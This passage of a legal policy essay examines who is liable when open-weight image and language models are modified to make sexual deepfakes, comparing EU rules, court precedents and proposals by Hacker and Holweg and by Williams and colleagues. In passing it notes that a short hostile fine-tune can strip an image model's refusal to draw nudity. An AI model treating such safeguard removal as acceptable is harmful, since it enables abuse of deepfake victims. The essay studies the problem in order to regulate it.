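Her largest obstacle is that the directive compensates only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or personal data files. An invasion of privacy is not enough by itself. A woman who is humiliated and loses a job offer after a deepfake circulates could not claim unless she also had a diagnosed condition, such as clinical depression. Without a diagnosis, she would have to use national law on privacy or personality rights, which usually requires her to prove fault.

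### When duties and liability separate

Suppose the office example, in which a man uses a website running a hobbyist's adapter to make a fake nude from a colleague's photograph, happens in the EU in 2027 with a newly released base model. Each party's likely position is as follows.

| Party | Duties as a model provider | Ban on undressing tools | Product liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original developer | Yes, if the model is general-purpose | Probably not, for weights alone | Possible, if it released the model commercially and the model was defective |
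| Hobbyist | No | Probably not | Probably not, without a commercial activity |
| Website owner | No | Yes | Yes, if the victim has a recognised injury |
| User | No | Probably not, for private use | No, but other laws apply |

The original developer could meet every duty in the first column and still be sued for a defective design. The website owner has no duties as a model provider, yet is the easiest to hold liable. If a court finds both the developer and the website owner liable, the victim can collect the full damages from either, and the user's crime doesn't reduce what they owe her.

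Hacker and Holweg suggest dividing the blame between developer and modifier by running the same tests on the original and modified models. If only the modified model produces the harmful output, the modifier is responsible. They also propose a voluntary archive of original models, so the comparison can still be run years later. Such an archive would provide useful evidence in a case like the Tennessee lawsuit.

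The comparison works well for a chatbot that gives bad advice after someone retrains it carelessly. It favors the developer too much when an image model refuses to draw nudity only until someone fine-tunes it for an hour, because the original model would pass the test even though its safeguard was nearly worthless. Hacker and Holweg accept elsewhere that a developer may have to guard against foreseeable alteration and misuse, so a fair comparison should include the original model after some hostile fine-tuning.

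National law can also create duties after a release. In 2013, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that Google had to act once it knew that its search box was suggesting defamatory phrases about a person. Hacker and Holweg expect courts to treat generative AI the same way. For an open-weight developer, a duty to act might mean reporting a known abusive adapter to the hub that hosts it.

### Three ways to deal with modifiers

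Williams and colleagues describe three approaches that lawmakers can combine. One is to regulate modifiers directly, for example by making them register, test the modified model or avoid certain training data. A regulator could then act against whoever created the danger. But Hugging Face alone hosted more than 900,000 models when they wrote the paper, many of them apparently derivatives, and modifiers range from multinational companies to individuals. Small firms might give up or ignore the rules, and people who intend harm would not register.

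Another approach is to regulate modification through the original developer. Lawmakers could require it to consider likely modifications in its risk assessment, leave a margin of safety and tell modifiers which changes are dangerous. There are far fewer original developers than modifiers to supervise, and some already do these things. However, many measures, such as checking customers' identities or monitoring how they fine-tune, are impractical once the weights are public. A cautious developer might also forbid modification altogether, and another might set up a subsidiary to do the fine-tuning that the rules forbid the parent company to do.

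Lawmakers could also publish guidance and clarify how existing civil law applies to modification, without passing new rules. Courts can deal with dangers that nobody predicted, and a company pays only when harm has occurred. But case law develops slowly, victims know much less than companies about how a model works, and the least careful modifiers are unlikely to read voluntary guidance.

Williams and colleagues recommend starting with guidance, then placing duties on original developers, and regulating modifiers only if harm continues. That order makes sense for powerful language models, where serious harm from derivatives is still mostly predicted, but the harm from sexual deepfakes is well documented, and guidance has had years to reduce it.

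They also sketch a rule for modifiers that depends less on computing power than the Commission's rule does. It would apply to anyone who knowingly and significantly weakens a model's safeguards, or who has other reasons to think a change could create an unacceptable risk. That person would have to register and show either that the risk had not risen too far or that new safeguards were keeping it down. The rule might well cover a commercial modifier who trained an image model to produce nudity after its developer had filtered it out.

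The sketch also requires the original model to be regulated already, because Williams and colleagues want to avoid extending supervision to models that were previously free of it. If lawmakers used SB 1047's definition of a covered model, or the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk, the rule would not apply to anyone who modifies Stable Diffusion.
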